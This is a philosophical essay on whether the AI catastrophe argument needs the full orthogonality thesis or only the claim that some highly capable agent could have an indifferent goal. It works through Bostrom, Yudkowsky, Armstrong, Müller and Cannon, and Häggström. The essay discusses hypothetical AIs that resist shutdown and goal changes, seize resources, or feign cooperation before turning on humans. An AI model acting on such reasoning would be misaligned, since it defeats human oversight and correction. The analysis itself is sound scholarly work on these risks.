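# How much orthogonality does the AI catastrophe argument need? "Any goal" versus "some indifferent goals"

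## What are orthogonality and instrumental convergence?

The orthogonality thesis is, roughly, that an agent's intelligence does not settle what it wants. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different aims would still have reason to pursue many of the same means, such as acquiring resources and ensuring their own survival. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave both theses the wording that later writers quote, and he acknowledged two pioneering papers on convergence that Stephen Omohundro wrote in 2008. Together the theses form the core of a well-known argument that a sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic for humanity.

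### Goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. If someone saves money only to visit a sister abroad, saving is an instrumental goal, and they would stop if the flight became free. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. Most people seem to care about their own survival for its own sake. Bostrom points out that an artificial agent need not, but it might still try to survive so that it can finish its work.

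Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher imagines someone whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Some philosophers would call this person irrational. Economists generally don't judge desires, and would consider the grass-counter as rational as anyone else who acts consistently on what they want. Bostrom's usage is close to the economists', but it also includes great skill at getting what one wants.

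Bostrom borrows a stranger case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for those on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and planning skill is what matters for predicting what a system would do. "Capability" is a more neutral name for that skill.

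### The two theses

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, picture a coordinate system with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other: each agent is a point, and any pair of values is possible. Chess computers give them a small example, since the programs differ enormously in strength while the goal stays the same. (They doubt, reasonably, that either intelligence or goals really fit on a single line.)

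The thesis is hedged with "more or less" because some combinations of intelligence and goals don't work. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated set of motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence*, which defends the thesis, adds goals so long that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* adds the self-contradictory goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Müller and Cannon read the hedge as covering only oddities like these, not ethical limits. That must be right, because otherwise one could accept the thesis and still hold that every very intelligent agent is good, which would leave the thesis close to empty.

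The thesis's other hedge is "in principle." Bostrom explains in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) a particular goal. He also thinks an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but this is a separate claim about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis could be true even if that claim were false.

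The instrumental convergence thesis is that several instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal;
- keeping its present final goals, because an agent that comes to want something else will stop working for what it wants now;
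- improving its own thinking;
- better technology;
- resources, since matter and energy are useful for almost any project.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that knowing this would let us make some predictions about an agent's instrumental goals even if we knew nothing about its final goals, provided the agent is at least minimally rational in choosing means to its goals.

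Statements of the instrumental convergence thesis vary in strength. Bostrom's official version covers only "a wide range" of final goals, but just before it he writes of "almost any" final goal, and Tarsney glosses the idea as a claim about most final goals. No version covers all of them. In an example from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would merely delay the milk by stopping to hoard resources. Even when something would help an agent achieve its goal, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it. Both Gallow and Thorstad (2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*) think Bostrom makes this inference too quickly.

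### The paperclip maximizer

The standard example is older than either thesis. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing its goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

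The story begins with people building a superintelligence and getting its goal wrong. Neither thesis gives us that. It is an assumption about engineers.

According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine could be brilliant and still want nothing but paperclips. This answers the objection that anything so clever would see how pointless paperclips are and find something better to do. Seeing how to make paperclips is a matter of capability, while caring about something else is a matter of final goals, and a machine can become more capable without coming to care about anything else. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it gives no reason to expect such a machine.

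The machine then starts to seek more metal and energy, because they let it make more paperclips. It also has reason to stop its makers from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would mean fewer paperclips. This step comes from instrumental convergence, and a machine that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would have much the same reasons. Even a modest goal may not prevent this. Bostrom notes that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to re-check its count, if there was nothing it would rather do and the checking did not sacrifice anything it cared about.

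People are a potential threat to the machine because they might interfere, and a resource because they are made of matter. If the machine can overcome all resistance, humanity loses everything. That condition is another assumption from outside the two theses, about how much power superintelligence brings. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom thinks it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could block any attempt to interfere with its top goal.

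Bostrom cautiously concluded in 2012 that we cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share the values we associate with wisdom, or that one with a goal like calculating pi would leave human interests alone. It might cooperate with us while that yielded more digits, then turn on us once it expected to gain more digits by destroying us. Gallow notes that Bostrom never fully sets out the argument from the two theses to catastrophe, even in the later book *Superintelligence*. In Gallow's reconstruction, orthogonality suggests that a superintelligent AI is unlikely to have desires like ours, and convergence suggests that it will probably threaten us whatever it desires. But the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom worded it supports only the weaker claim that such an AI might not have desires like ours.

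### All, some, most and possibly

Such differences are easier to see in logical notation than in English. Logicians write ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is at least one", and call both quantifiers. They write ◇ for "it is possible that". On the standard account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic*, a sentence beginning with ◇ is true when the rest of it holds in some possible world, meaning some complete way things could be.

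The entries below pair three levels of capability with four final goals, assuming that each agent has just one of these goals. They follow Bostrom's thesis, including his exception for simple systems with complicated motivations.

| Capability | Make paperclips | Calculate digits of pi | Promote human welfare | Increase human suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | possible | possible | not possible | not possible |
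| Human-level | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Superhuman | possible | possible | possible | possible |

The top row has two gaps because a very simple system could not represent a concept as complicated as human welfare or human suffering. Making paperclips and calculating pi are indifferent goals because human welfare has no weight in them. Increasing suffering is a hostile goal because harm to humans counts as a gain in itself.

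Write Has(a, g, c) for "agent a has final goal g and capability c". The claim that every goal can go with every level of capability is then

∀g ∀c ◇∃a Has(a, g, c)

and on this grid it is false, because two of the twelve cells are empty. With "more or less" in front of each "every" it can pass, and that is the work the hedge does. If we look only at the superhuman row, the unhedged claim is true: for every goal in the grid, a superhuman agent with that goal is possible.

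A much smaller claim is that at least one indifferent goal can go with superhuman capability:

∃g (g is indifferent, and ◇∃a Has(a, g, superhuman))

The paperclip cell is enough to make this "some" claim true. Logicians call such a case a witness, and the pi cell is a second one.

Suppose a philosopher persuades us that no superhuman agent could have human suffering as its final goal. One cell in the bottom row goes blank. The claim about every goal is then false, even for superhuman agents, but the claim about some indifferent goal is unaffected. To refute that second claim, the philosopher would have to show that no superhuman agent could have the paperclip goal, the pi goal, or any other indifferent goal that a larger grid would include.

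"Most" is harder to interpret than either. Ten of the grid's twelve cells are possible, so most combinations in it are possible. But if I added a hundred columns for other trivial goals, the proportion would change even though nothing in the world had. Real goals are endless in number, so "most goals" means little without a way to weigh them against each other. Gallow and Tarsney both weigh them by imagining that an agent's desires are drawn at random.

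It also matters which class "most" refers to. *Quantifiers and Quantification* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) gives the example of "most planets are visible to the naked eye", which doesn't mean that most things are planets and visible. Similarly, "most possible goals are indifferent to humans" and "most of the AI systems that people build will be indifferent to humans" are about different classes, so the first could be true while the second is false. The grid provides no evidence for or against the second, because a cell marked "possible" means only that such an agent could exist, and doesn't indicate how many there will be, if any.

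### The order of the words

When a sentence contains both "every" and "some", their order can change the sentence's meaning. The University of Washington's *The Order of Mixed Quantifiers*, a handout for logic students, gives the example that everyone may like someone without there being any one person whom everyone likes.

Let d stand for a possible design for an agent, and Can(d, g) for "an agent of design d could have final goal g". Then compare:

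∀g ∃d Can(d, g): for every goal, there is a possible design that could have it.

∃d ∀g Can(d, g): there is a possible design that could have every goal.

The first can be true even if each goal needs its own design and the paperclip maker and the pi calculator have nothing in common inside. The second requires a single design that could be given any goal. If the second is true then so is the first, but not the other way round.

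Yudkowsky explicitly defines the orthogonality thesis as a claim that at least one suitable agent exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. It doesn't require every design to accept every goal, and some don't. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can care only about direct functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and couldn't easily be adapted to care about creating huge diamonds in the world. This is not an objection to the thesis, since some other design might care about diamonds. Yudkowsky also mentions mathematical specifications, for agents with enormous computing power, that leave the choice of goal entirely open. If those count as designs, the "slot" claim may also be true, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on it. We can't infer from either claim which goals a particular way of building AI would produce.

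Armstrong takes the orthogonality thesis to be about which agents could exist. Bostrom's phrase "freely vary" can be misread to mean that a single agent's goals might change into anything over time. Armstrong's reading is compatible with instrumental convergence, which if anything suggests that an agent's goals would stay stable, since a capable paperclip maximizer has reason to make sure that it keeps wanting paperclips.

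The paperclip story uses only one cell of the grid, the one that pairs superhuman capability with the goal of making paperclips. It would work just as well if the cell for human suffering were empty. Dung makes a similar observation about the literature in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, noting that the orthogonality thesis entails that a superintelligence could have bad goals, and may well be logically stronger than that. Does the argument for catastrophe need the whole grid, or only one cell?

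## What do the universal and existential premises each say?

The existential premise can mean either that a superhuman paperclip maximizer could exist or that somebody will build one. Both claims are distinct from the universal premise that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal.

### Three premises

The universal premise, U for short, is the orthogonality thesis in the notation of the grid. For more or less every final goal and every level of capability, there could be an agent that has both:

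U: ∀g ∀c ◇∃a Has(a, g, c)

The existential premise has two readings. On the possible reading, there could be a highly capable agent with an indifferent goal:

E-possible: ◇∃a ∃g (Indifferent(g) and Has(a, g, high))

On the actual reading, somebody will build one:

E-actual: ∃a ∃g (Built(a) and Indifferent(g) and Has(a, g, high))

Built(a) covers both the agents that people build and any that their machines go on to build. E-actual has no ◇ in it, because it is a prediction. (The earlier one-cell formula had ∃g in front of the ◇. If the list of goals is the same in every possible world, and indifference depends only on what the goal is, the two versions come to the same thing.)

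The goal g that an agent "has" must be everything the agent wants for its own sake, taken together. If g could be just one of the agent's final goals, a clever mathematician who loves the digits of pi for their own sake would already make E-actual true, because that goal is indifferent. Yet this mathematician is no danger to anyone, because mathematicians usually care about other people too.

### One agent per goal

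U requires only one possible agent for each goal, though the word "every" can make it look like a claim about all AI systems. Written out in full, U is a long list of claims joined by "and": an agent that wants paperclips is possible, and an agent that wants digits of pi is possible, and an agent that wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay (another of Bostrom's examples) is possible, and so on. E-possible keeps only the claims about indifferent goals and joins them with "or".

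Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* imagines a billion yes-or-no choices in the design of a mind, which makes at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. Each design is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false, and a chance for a claim that at least one mind has some property to be true. A 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, makes the same argument with a trillion bits, and advises against saying either that all minds do something or that none do. The claim that no clever machine could want paperclips is universal in this sense, because it covers every clever machine.

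But the huge number proves less than it seems to, because a theorem can rule out every case at once, however many there are. For example, there are infinitely many integers, and none has two different prime factorizations. Anton Geraschenko made this objection below Yudkowsky's page, in a discussion that began with Geraschenko (2016), *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*. He thinks there may well be theorems showing that high enough cognitive power restricts an agent's goals.

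### What follows from what

U implies E-possible. If U is true, there could be an agent with superhuman capability whose goal is to make paperclips. That goal is indifferent, so there could be a highly capable agent with an indifferent goal. This inference requires only that the goals U covers include at least one indifferent goal.

This proof works only if the exceptions allowed by "more or less every goal" don't include all the indifferent goals. The exceptions that defenders of the thesis make are oddities, and the defenders disagree about some of them. Yudkowsky excludes goals that nobody would know how to pursue, such as making a cryptographic hash (a scrambled numerical fingerprint) of the universe's quantum state come out as zero as often as possible. Armstrong allows logically impossible goals, such as disproving a basic rule of classical logic, because an agent could still try and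 would soon discover the problem. Neither excludes making paperclips, which is an indifferent goal, so the proof works.

The step from U to E-possible also depends on what kind of possibility ◇ means. Bostrom's thesis is about logical possibility, and an agent could be logically possible but need more computing power than the universe could supply. So U could be true in Bostrom's sense even if no physically possible machine had an indifferent goal. To get E-possible for physically possible machines, we need U to hold for them too.

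That gap is wide. Yudkowsky reports that, as of early 2017, the most recent designs for fully self-reflective agents with freely chosen goals needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they reasoned about. For a size of 10, that is about 2^(2^10) steps, a number with more than 300 digits. Yudkowsky answers that there is no known reason why efficient versions should exist for agents that want happy lives but not for agents that want paperclips. This is a fair challenge to someone who expects only kind machines to be feasible, but it doesn't prove that a paperclip maximizer is feasible.

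E-actual also entails E-possible, because anything somebody builds must have been possible. None of the other entailments hold. The small made-up universes below are enough to check this. Each has one capability level, superhuman, and the four goals from the grid.

| Toy universe | Goals that superhuman agents could have | Goals of the agents that somebody builds | U | E-possible | E-actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
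| Careful | all four | human welfare | true | true | false |
| Narrow | paperclips | paperclips | false | true | true |
| Lucky | paperclips, human welfare | human welfare | false | true | false |

In the Careful universe, engineers build one superhuman machine, which promotes human welfare, and never build another. A paperclip maximizer is still possible there, but nobody ever builds one. So neither U nor E-possible implies E-actual.

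In the Narrow universe, some law of cognition makes every superhuman mind want paperclips, and somebody builds such a mind. E-actual is true there, but U is false because no superhuman agent could want to calculate pi, promote human welfare or increase suffering. So E-actual doesn't imply U. In the Lucky universe, only E-possible is true, so E-possible doesn't imply U either.

E-possible is weaker than U, because U implies it but not the reverse. E-actual is not weaker, although the existential premise is often described that way, because neither E-actual nor U implies the other. Replacing U with E-actual drops many claims about agents that count sand but adds a forecast. The two premises also depend on different evidence. Building a superhuman paperclip maximizer would settle E-actual without showing whether a superhuman agent could want to count sand. A complete theory of possible minds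 would settle U, but E-actual would stay open if the theory didn't cover who will build what.

Denying E-possible means holding that every possible highly capable agent gives human welfare some weight, whether positive or negative. E-possible would therefore be false if every such agent hated humans.

### Ultraweak, weak and strong

Yudkowsky distinguishes several strengths of the orthogonality thesis, and grants that the size of the design space would persuade a sceptic only of the "ultraweak" one. The same argument would suggest that some possible mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5. We might accept that and still expect such minds to be feeble, to have other defects, or to be unable to get past a certain intelligence. Yudkowsky doesn't define the ultraweak thesis, but it seems to be that some possible mind wants paperclips, whatever else may be wrong with it. If so, the size of the design space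 can't by itself establish E-possible, let alone U, because E-possible requires a highly capable agent.

The weak form is that some possible agent makes paperclips because it wants paperclips, given that making them is a tractable goal. Yudkowsky explains "tractable" with a story in which aliens credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. A mind can therefore work out which plan yields the most paperclips, and an agent could do this and act on the answer without being paid. Extending this claim to every tractable goal, at every level of intelligence, gives U with a particular list of exceptions. E-possible is the same claim about paperclips alone, at a high level of intelligence.

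The strong form adds that such an agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated. If aliens paid a superintelligent version of you to make paperclips, an agent that simply wanted paperclips could make at least as many. That would be false if the unpaid agent needed a blind spot to stop it noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the blind spot impaired the rest of its thinking. The strong form goes beyond U. If every goal could go with every level of capability, but paperclip maximizers needed ten times as much hardware as other agents to reach each level, U would be true and the strong form would be false.

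In comments on Yudkowsky's page, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called Yudkowsky's 99 percent confidence in orthogonality "way too high". Yudkowsky had proposed to count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95 percent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had in mind a stricter test, in which the gap would shrink towards zero as systems became more sophisticated, but he thought 99 percent was too high even if the maximizer had to be only 50 percent as efficient. They disagreed less about the effect of a small gap. In Christiano's rough model, two projects race to take over the world, and their productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5 percent handicap still has about a 48 percent chance of being the more productive.

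Christiano also remarked that, if orthogonality failed, human values seemed much more likely than paperclips to be a goal that powerful agents couldn't pursue. For example, powerful agents might be able to stably pursue only goals about their own sensory input, because training can check only those goals. U would then be false, but E-possible could still be true, since an agent that cares only about a reward signal gives human welfare no weight. Refuting U therefore isn't necessarily reassuring, and Christiano expected most plausible failures of orthogonality to be bad news.

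Yudkowsky uses the term "value loadability" for a much more demanding claim, that people could feasibly use at least one method of developing advanced agents that lets them choose the goal. This requires a single design that could take any goal and that humans could manage to build. U doesn't imply it, and E-possible certainly doesn't. If true, it is good news, because anyone who had such a method and could specify a good goal could use the method to build an agent with that goal.

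### Armstrong's narrower thesis

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong begins his defence of orthogonality by conceding that goals like wanting to be stupid make the thesis false if taken literally. He sets those goals aside, and also drops lower levels of intelligence, since anyone can make a clever agent stupider. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal isn't too complicated and isn't about the agent's own intelligence.

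"Can exist" might mean that such agents are possible in theory, or that we could build them if we could build AI at all. Armstrong argues directly for the restricted thesis about agents that are possible in theory. For agents we could build, he thinks the arguments make the thesis more likely but don't prove it. He therefore defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals, with the same two exclusions. He says this keeps nearly all the practical implications of the stronger version.

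The little-constraint thesis lies between U and E-possible. It allows some gaps in the grid, which U doesn't, but it can't allow every indifferent goal to be missing, because that would be a very large constraint. It doesn't imply E-actual, even in the version about what we could build. Armstrong notes that the builders of the first AIs will use specific methods, probably aimed at a narrow part of the space of goals. For these designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

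Armstrong argues that orthogonality is plausible by showing what a critic would have to claim. If no efficient machine that could exist in our world could have some goal G, then a human society that badly wanted to design a machine with that goal would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. No pattern of training or evolutionary pressure could produce one either. These are bold claims, but a critic of U has to make them about only one goal, while a critic of E-possible has to make them about every indifferent goal.

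The least convincing item on Armstrong's list is that a human society with enough resources and motivation could not achieve G, where the society itself counts as the intelligent system. A society could make paperclips if its survival depended on it, but it would make them only as a means to survive, so it isn't an example of an agent with paperclips as its final goal. The same problem applies to the aliens' million dollars. Armstrong's solution is to combine the threat and the threatened agent in one machine. A simple subsystem checks progress towards G and punishes the rest of the machine, which is intelligent and wants above all to survive. Whether G is then the final goal of the whole machine depends on what we count as the agent, though this may not matter much for predicting what the machine would do.

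Armstrong's argument about oracles avoids the problem in a different way. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose we could build one, and also had an AI of merely human ability that wanted G. Before acting, this second AI could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the best one for G. The combined system would be superintelligent and would pursue G. The same method works for any goal that we can give to a human-level AI, which is more than U requires.

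Armstrong also separates two ways of opposing orthogonality. "Incompleteness" is the claim that no superintelligence we design could have goals from certain large categories. "Convergence" is the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of human motivations today. Incompleteness is enough to contradict orthogonality. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, complains that Armstrong then argues only against Convergence, which is a stronger claim than a critic of orthogonality needs. The complaint is only partly fair, because Armstrong says that the case against Convergence also counts, less strongly, against Incompleteness, and the oracle argument would apply to any goal the critic says a superintelligence couldn't have.

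Neither claim contradicts E-possible. Even if every superintelligence converged on a few goals, calculating pi might be one of them. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which the blogger lumpenspace posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, defends roughly this kind of view. The post concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximizer exists somewhere among possible minds, but disputes that such a goal would last through realistic training, self-modification and competition. Lumpenspace expects the winners to be agents that value intelligence for its own sake, and doesn't promise that they will love humans. An agent whose only final goal is more intelligence has an indifferent goal. So if lumpenspace is right, and the winners want nothing else, this argument against orthogonality could support E-actual.

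### Looser wordings

Many writers state the premise more briefly, and the short versions don't all make the same claim. Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk with the premise "Any level of intelligence can go with any goals." This is U without the hedge, so Armstrong's counterexamples refute it as worded, though Müller and Cannon clearly mean the hedged version. But just before, they write that the argument requires a superintelligent AI to be "not necessarily ethical", which is a far weaker claim. It means that there could be a superintelligent AI that isn't ethical, so it has a ◇ and a "some", like E-possible. It is slightly weaker than E-possible, because a superintelligence that hated us would satisfy it too. Müller and Cannon call orthogonality "much stronger" than denying that more intelligent beings are automatically more ethical, though they have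 a further reason for this, about reflecting on goals.

Dung's smaller claim, that a superintelligence could have morally bad goals, is about as strong as "not necessarily ethical". In the Narrow universe, orthogonality is false, but a superintelligence could still have a bad goal, if turning people into paperclips counts as bad. So orthogonality is the stronger claim, as Dung suspected.

Tarsney roughly glosses orthogonality as the claim that high capability doesn't guarantee that a system will have "any particular final goals". Read strictly, this claim doesn't imply E-possible. If every superhuman agent had to want either human happiness or human freedom, high capability would guarantee neither goal, but every possible superhuman agent would care about us. E-possible doesn't imply this claim either, because in the Narrow universe high capability guarantees a particular goal, paperclips.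 Tarsney's examples of goals that capability doesn't guarantee include human welfare. If having that goal means giving human welfare any positive weight at all, the gloss comes much closer to what the catastrophe argument uses, though an agent without that goal could still be hostile rather than indifferent.

Claims of this smaller kind predate the term "orthogonality". Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which greater intelligence might make an AI treat people better. The AI might find kindness useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that these routes are either insufficient or unlikely to work unless designers deliberately arrange for them. The title is true if a superintelligence that isn't benevolent is possible. The claim that the routes are unlikely to work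 is about the systems people will build, and no version of U supports it. Geraschenko worries that people may conflate these two kinds of claim, switching without noticing between a reading of orthogonality that is "true-but-useless" and one that is "useful-but-implausible".

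## What is lost, and what is avoided, by giving up the universal premise?

Replacing U with E-possible protects the argument against some criticisms but not others, depending on which agents the critic wants to rule out.

| If the critic is right that | U | E-possible | E-actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| a few goals can't go with high capability | false, unless "more or less" covers them | unaffected | open |
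| every highly capable agent gives human welfare some weight | false | false | false |
| highly capable agents usually come to care about human welfare | unaffected | unaffected | less likely |

### Odd goals and crowded environments

Some goals concern the agent's own reasoning as well as results. Yudkowsky's example is making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips, and he exempts such goals from the orthogonality thesis. Circular preferences are also awkward, because someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea can't settle on a best drink. Geraschenko reports that defenders of orthogonality don't count such preferences as goals.

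Geraschenko finds this worrying, because a better understanding of intelligence might force further exclusions. If we end up counting something as a goal only when a powerful agent can have it, the orthogonality thesis becomes true by definition. That is a fair complaint against U, whose content depends on where the list of exceptions ends. Yudkowsky replied that every argument he knew of that relies on orthogonality would still work without circular preferences, since a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer should both still be possible. E-possible requires even less, only that the exceptions leave at least one indifferent goal, wherever the list ends.

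In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) looked for weaknesses in orthogonality and instrumental convergence by considering self-referential contradictions, a challenge from physics, moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. He judged the criticisms "far from conclusive" but serious enough to call for caution about predictions.

A subtler exception is a machine that changes its goal on purpose. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that would gain if a woman, Alice, were nice to it, so it promises her a reward. Once she has been nice, the AI would only lose by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this, so she isn't nice. The AI would do better if it could visibly rewrite its own goal so that it hated breaking promises.

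In the paper's opening story, a young paperclip maximizer fears that its programmers will switch it off, and it knows they wouldn't believe a promise to care about them. So it actually changes its goal, giving equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires, and later adds the flourishing of humanity. It no longer wants to turn people into paperclips by the time it is strong enough to do so.

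An AI would change its goal in this way only if it expected the change to serve its old goal, it cared how other agents would treat it, and those agents could at least partly observe its goal. An AI far more powerful than everything around it doesn't have to care how others treat it, and Miller and colleagues accept that the full orthogonality thesis holds for such an AI. At the other extreme, many evenly matched AIs compete for the resources they need to survive. Each can gain a slight advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal for whatever makes it a better ally or a more frightening enemy, and those that refuse die out. The survivors might all end up with nearly the same goal.

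Miller and colleagues call orthogonality "strong" if nearly every pairing of goal and intelligence works in every environment, and "weak" if each pairing works in at least one environment. Yudkowsky uses the same adjectives for a different distinction, partly about efficiency. Miller and colleagues claim to refute only the strong version. U is closer to their weak version, because ◇∃a requires only that such an agent could exist in some possible situation, so their examples do not refute either U or E-possible. The competitive case is not very comforting either, because a machine that has to bargain with humans has a reason to put human welfare into its goal, but one surrounded by rival AIs has a reason to please the rivals.

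### Must a superintelligence be moral?

Giving up U is much less help against someone who thinks that any sufficiently intelligent agent would be moral. Müller and Cannon come close to this view in their criticism of the standard argument, which they reconstruct with two premises:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they wouldn't be able to control it.
2. The orthogonality thesis is true.

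The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first premise uses what they call general intelligence, so a superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds ours in virtually every domain. The second uses what they call instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to a given goal. The argument then has the same flaw as "feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark", which uses "light" in two senses.

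Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. If it means general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, so an agent much better than us at everything should be able to as well. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise looks doubtful. Some programs already play Go better than any human, but they are not dangerous because they have no information about the world beyond the board.

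A game-playing machine would become dangerous only by considering that wider world. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realizes it could play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can get that far would stop before considering whether its goal is worth having. They list fourteen thoughts that a superhuman Go player might have. The first four include "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and killing all humans to improve its chances. The other ten include that keeping promises is better than breaking them and that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think that the machine in the standard argument can have the first four thoughts but not the rest, and that this restriction is arbitrary.

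Replacing U with E-possible doesn't remove the problem, because "highly capable" can have the same two meanings. But the defender has less to prove. Müller and Cannon argue from the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals. To refute E-possible, they would have to show that every possible general intelligence does this and ends up caring about people.

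Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental, as far as anyone has shown. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and thinks how often it would do so is an open question. But a machine whose goal is to make paperclips needs some standard to decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Until its goal changes, that standard is how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and by that standard it should nearly always keep the goal it has.

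Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximizer and any paperclips it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer obeys, it gets a permanent heap of 10^17 paperclips, so it adopts the new goal for the sake of paperclips.

On the fourteen thoughts, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. The Go player could also consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. Its only goal is to win at Go. If "negative utility" therefore means fewer wins, the claim is false whenever the killing leaves the number of wins unchanged, and a clever machine would reject it.

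This answer assumes that "better" and "worse" have no meaning independent of the machine's goal, which Müller and Cannon would dispute. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't rise above its narrow view and adopt a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now admits that this was somewhat circular, because it took for granted that such stable final goals are possible.

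To close the gap, a critic would have to establish what Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", which consists of three claims:

- there are objective moral truths (moral realism);
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them;
- any such agent that learns them will act on them (a strong form of moral internalism).

An intelligent paperclip maximizer would be possible if there were no moral truths for it to find, if it were unable to find them, or if it found them and didn't care.

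If all three claims are true, U is false, and E-possible is also false if the true morality gives human welfare any weight. Even then, a superintelligence might destroy us. Bostrom has considered that the true morality might be to maximize pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral superintelligence might use our atoms for something that produces more pleasure. It would not be indifferent to us, since our pleasure would count as much as anyone's.

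*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a current version of the realist argument, comparing moral truths to theorems, which are the same whether a human or an AI proves them. It concludes that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. This conclusion depends heavily on the AI being a genuine moral agent. If some highly capable machine could fail to be one, E-possible could still be true. The comparison with mathematics doesn't rule out such a machine, because a proof that there are infinitely many primes doesn't give anyone a reason to value primes.

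Only a minority of specialists in metaethics appear to favour both moral realism and internalism. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 65 percent of these specialists accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 percent towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, roughly 27 percent would favour both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the real figure lower. Many internalists also hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal, or practically rational, and a superintelligence might not be.

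Dung argues that even the strong version of internalism wouldn't help. Strong internalists don't usually deny that there could be an amoralist, such as a professor who writes excellent ethics papers and gives good moral advice but feels no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. They say that she isn't making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because she uses "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong. So if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists could conclude only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

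This is a good reply to anyone who treats internalism as a claim about which judgments count as moral. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that a mind without genuine moral understanding would also be bad at other things. Yudkowsky argues that such a mind need not have this handicap. His paperclip maximizer can predict very accurately what humans will say and think about right and wrong, and it has no other gap in its factual knowledge. If it can build structures that capture the whole energy of a star, refusing to call it intelligent doesn't make it less powerful. To show that the handicap is real, the critic needs evidence rather than a definition.

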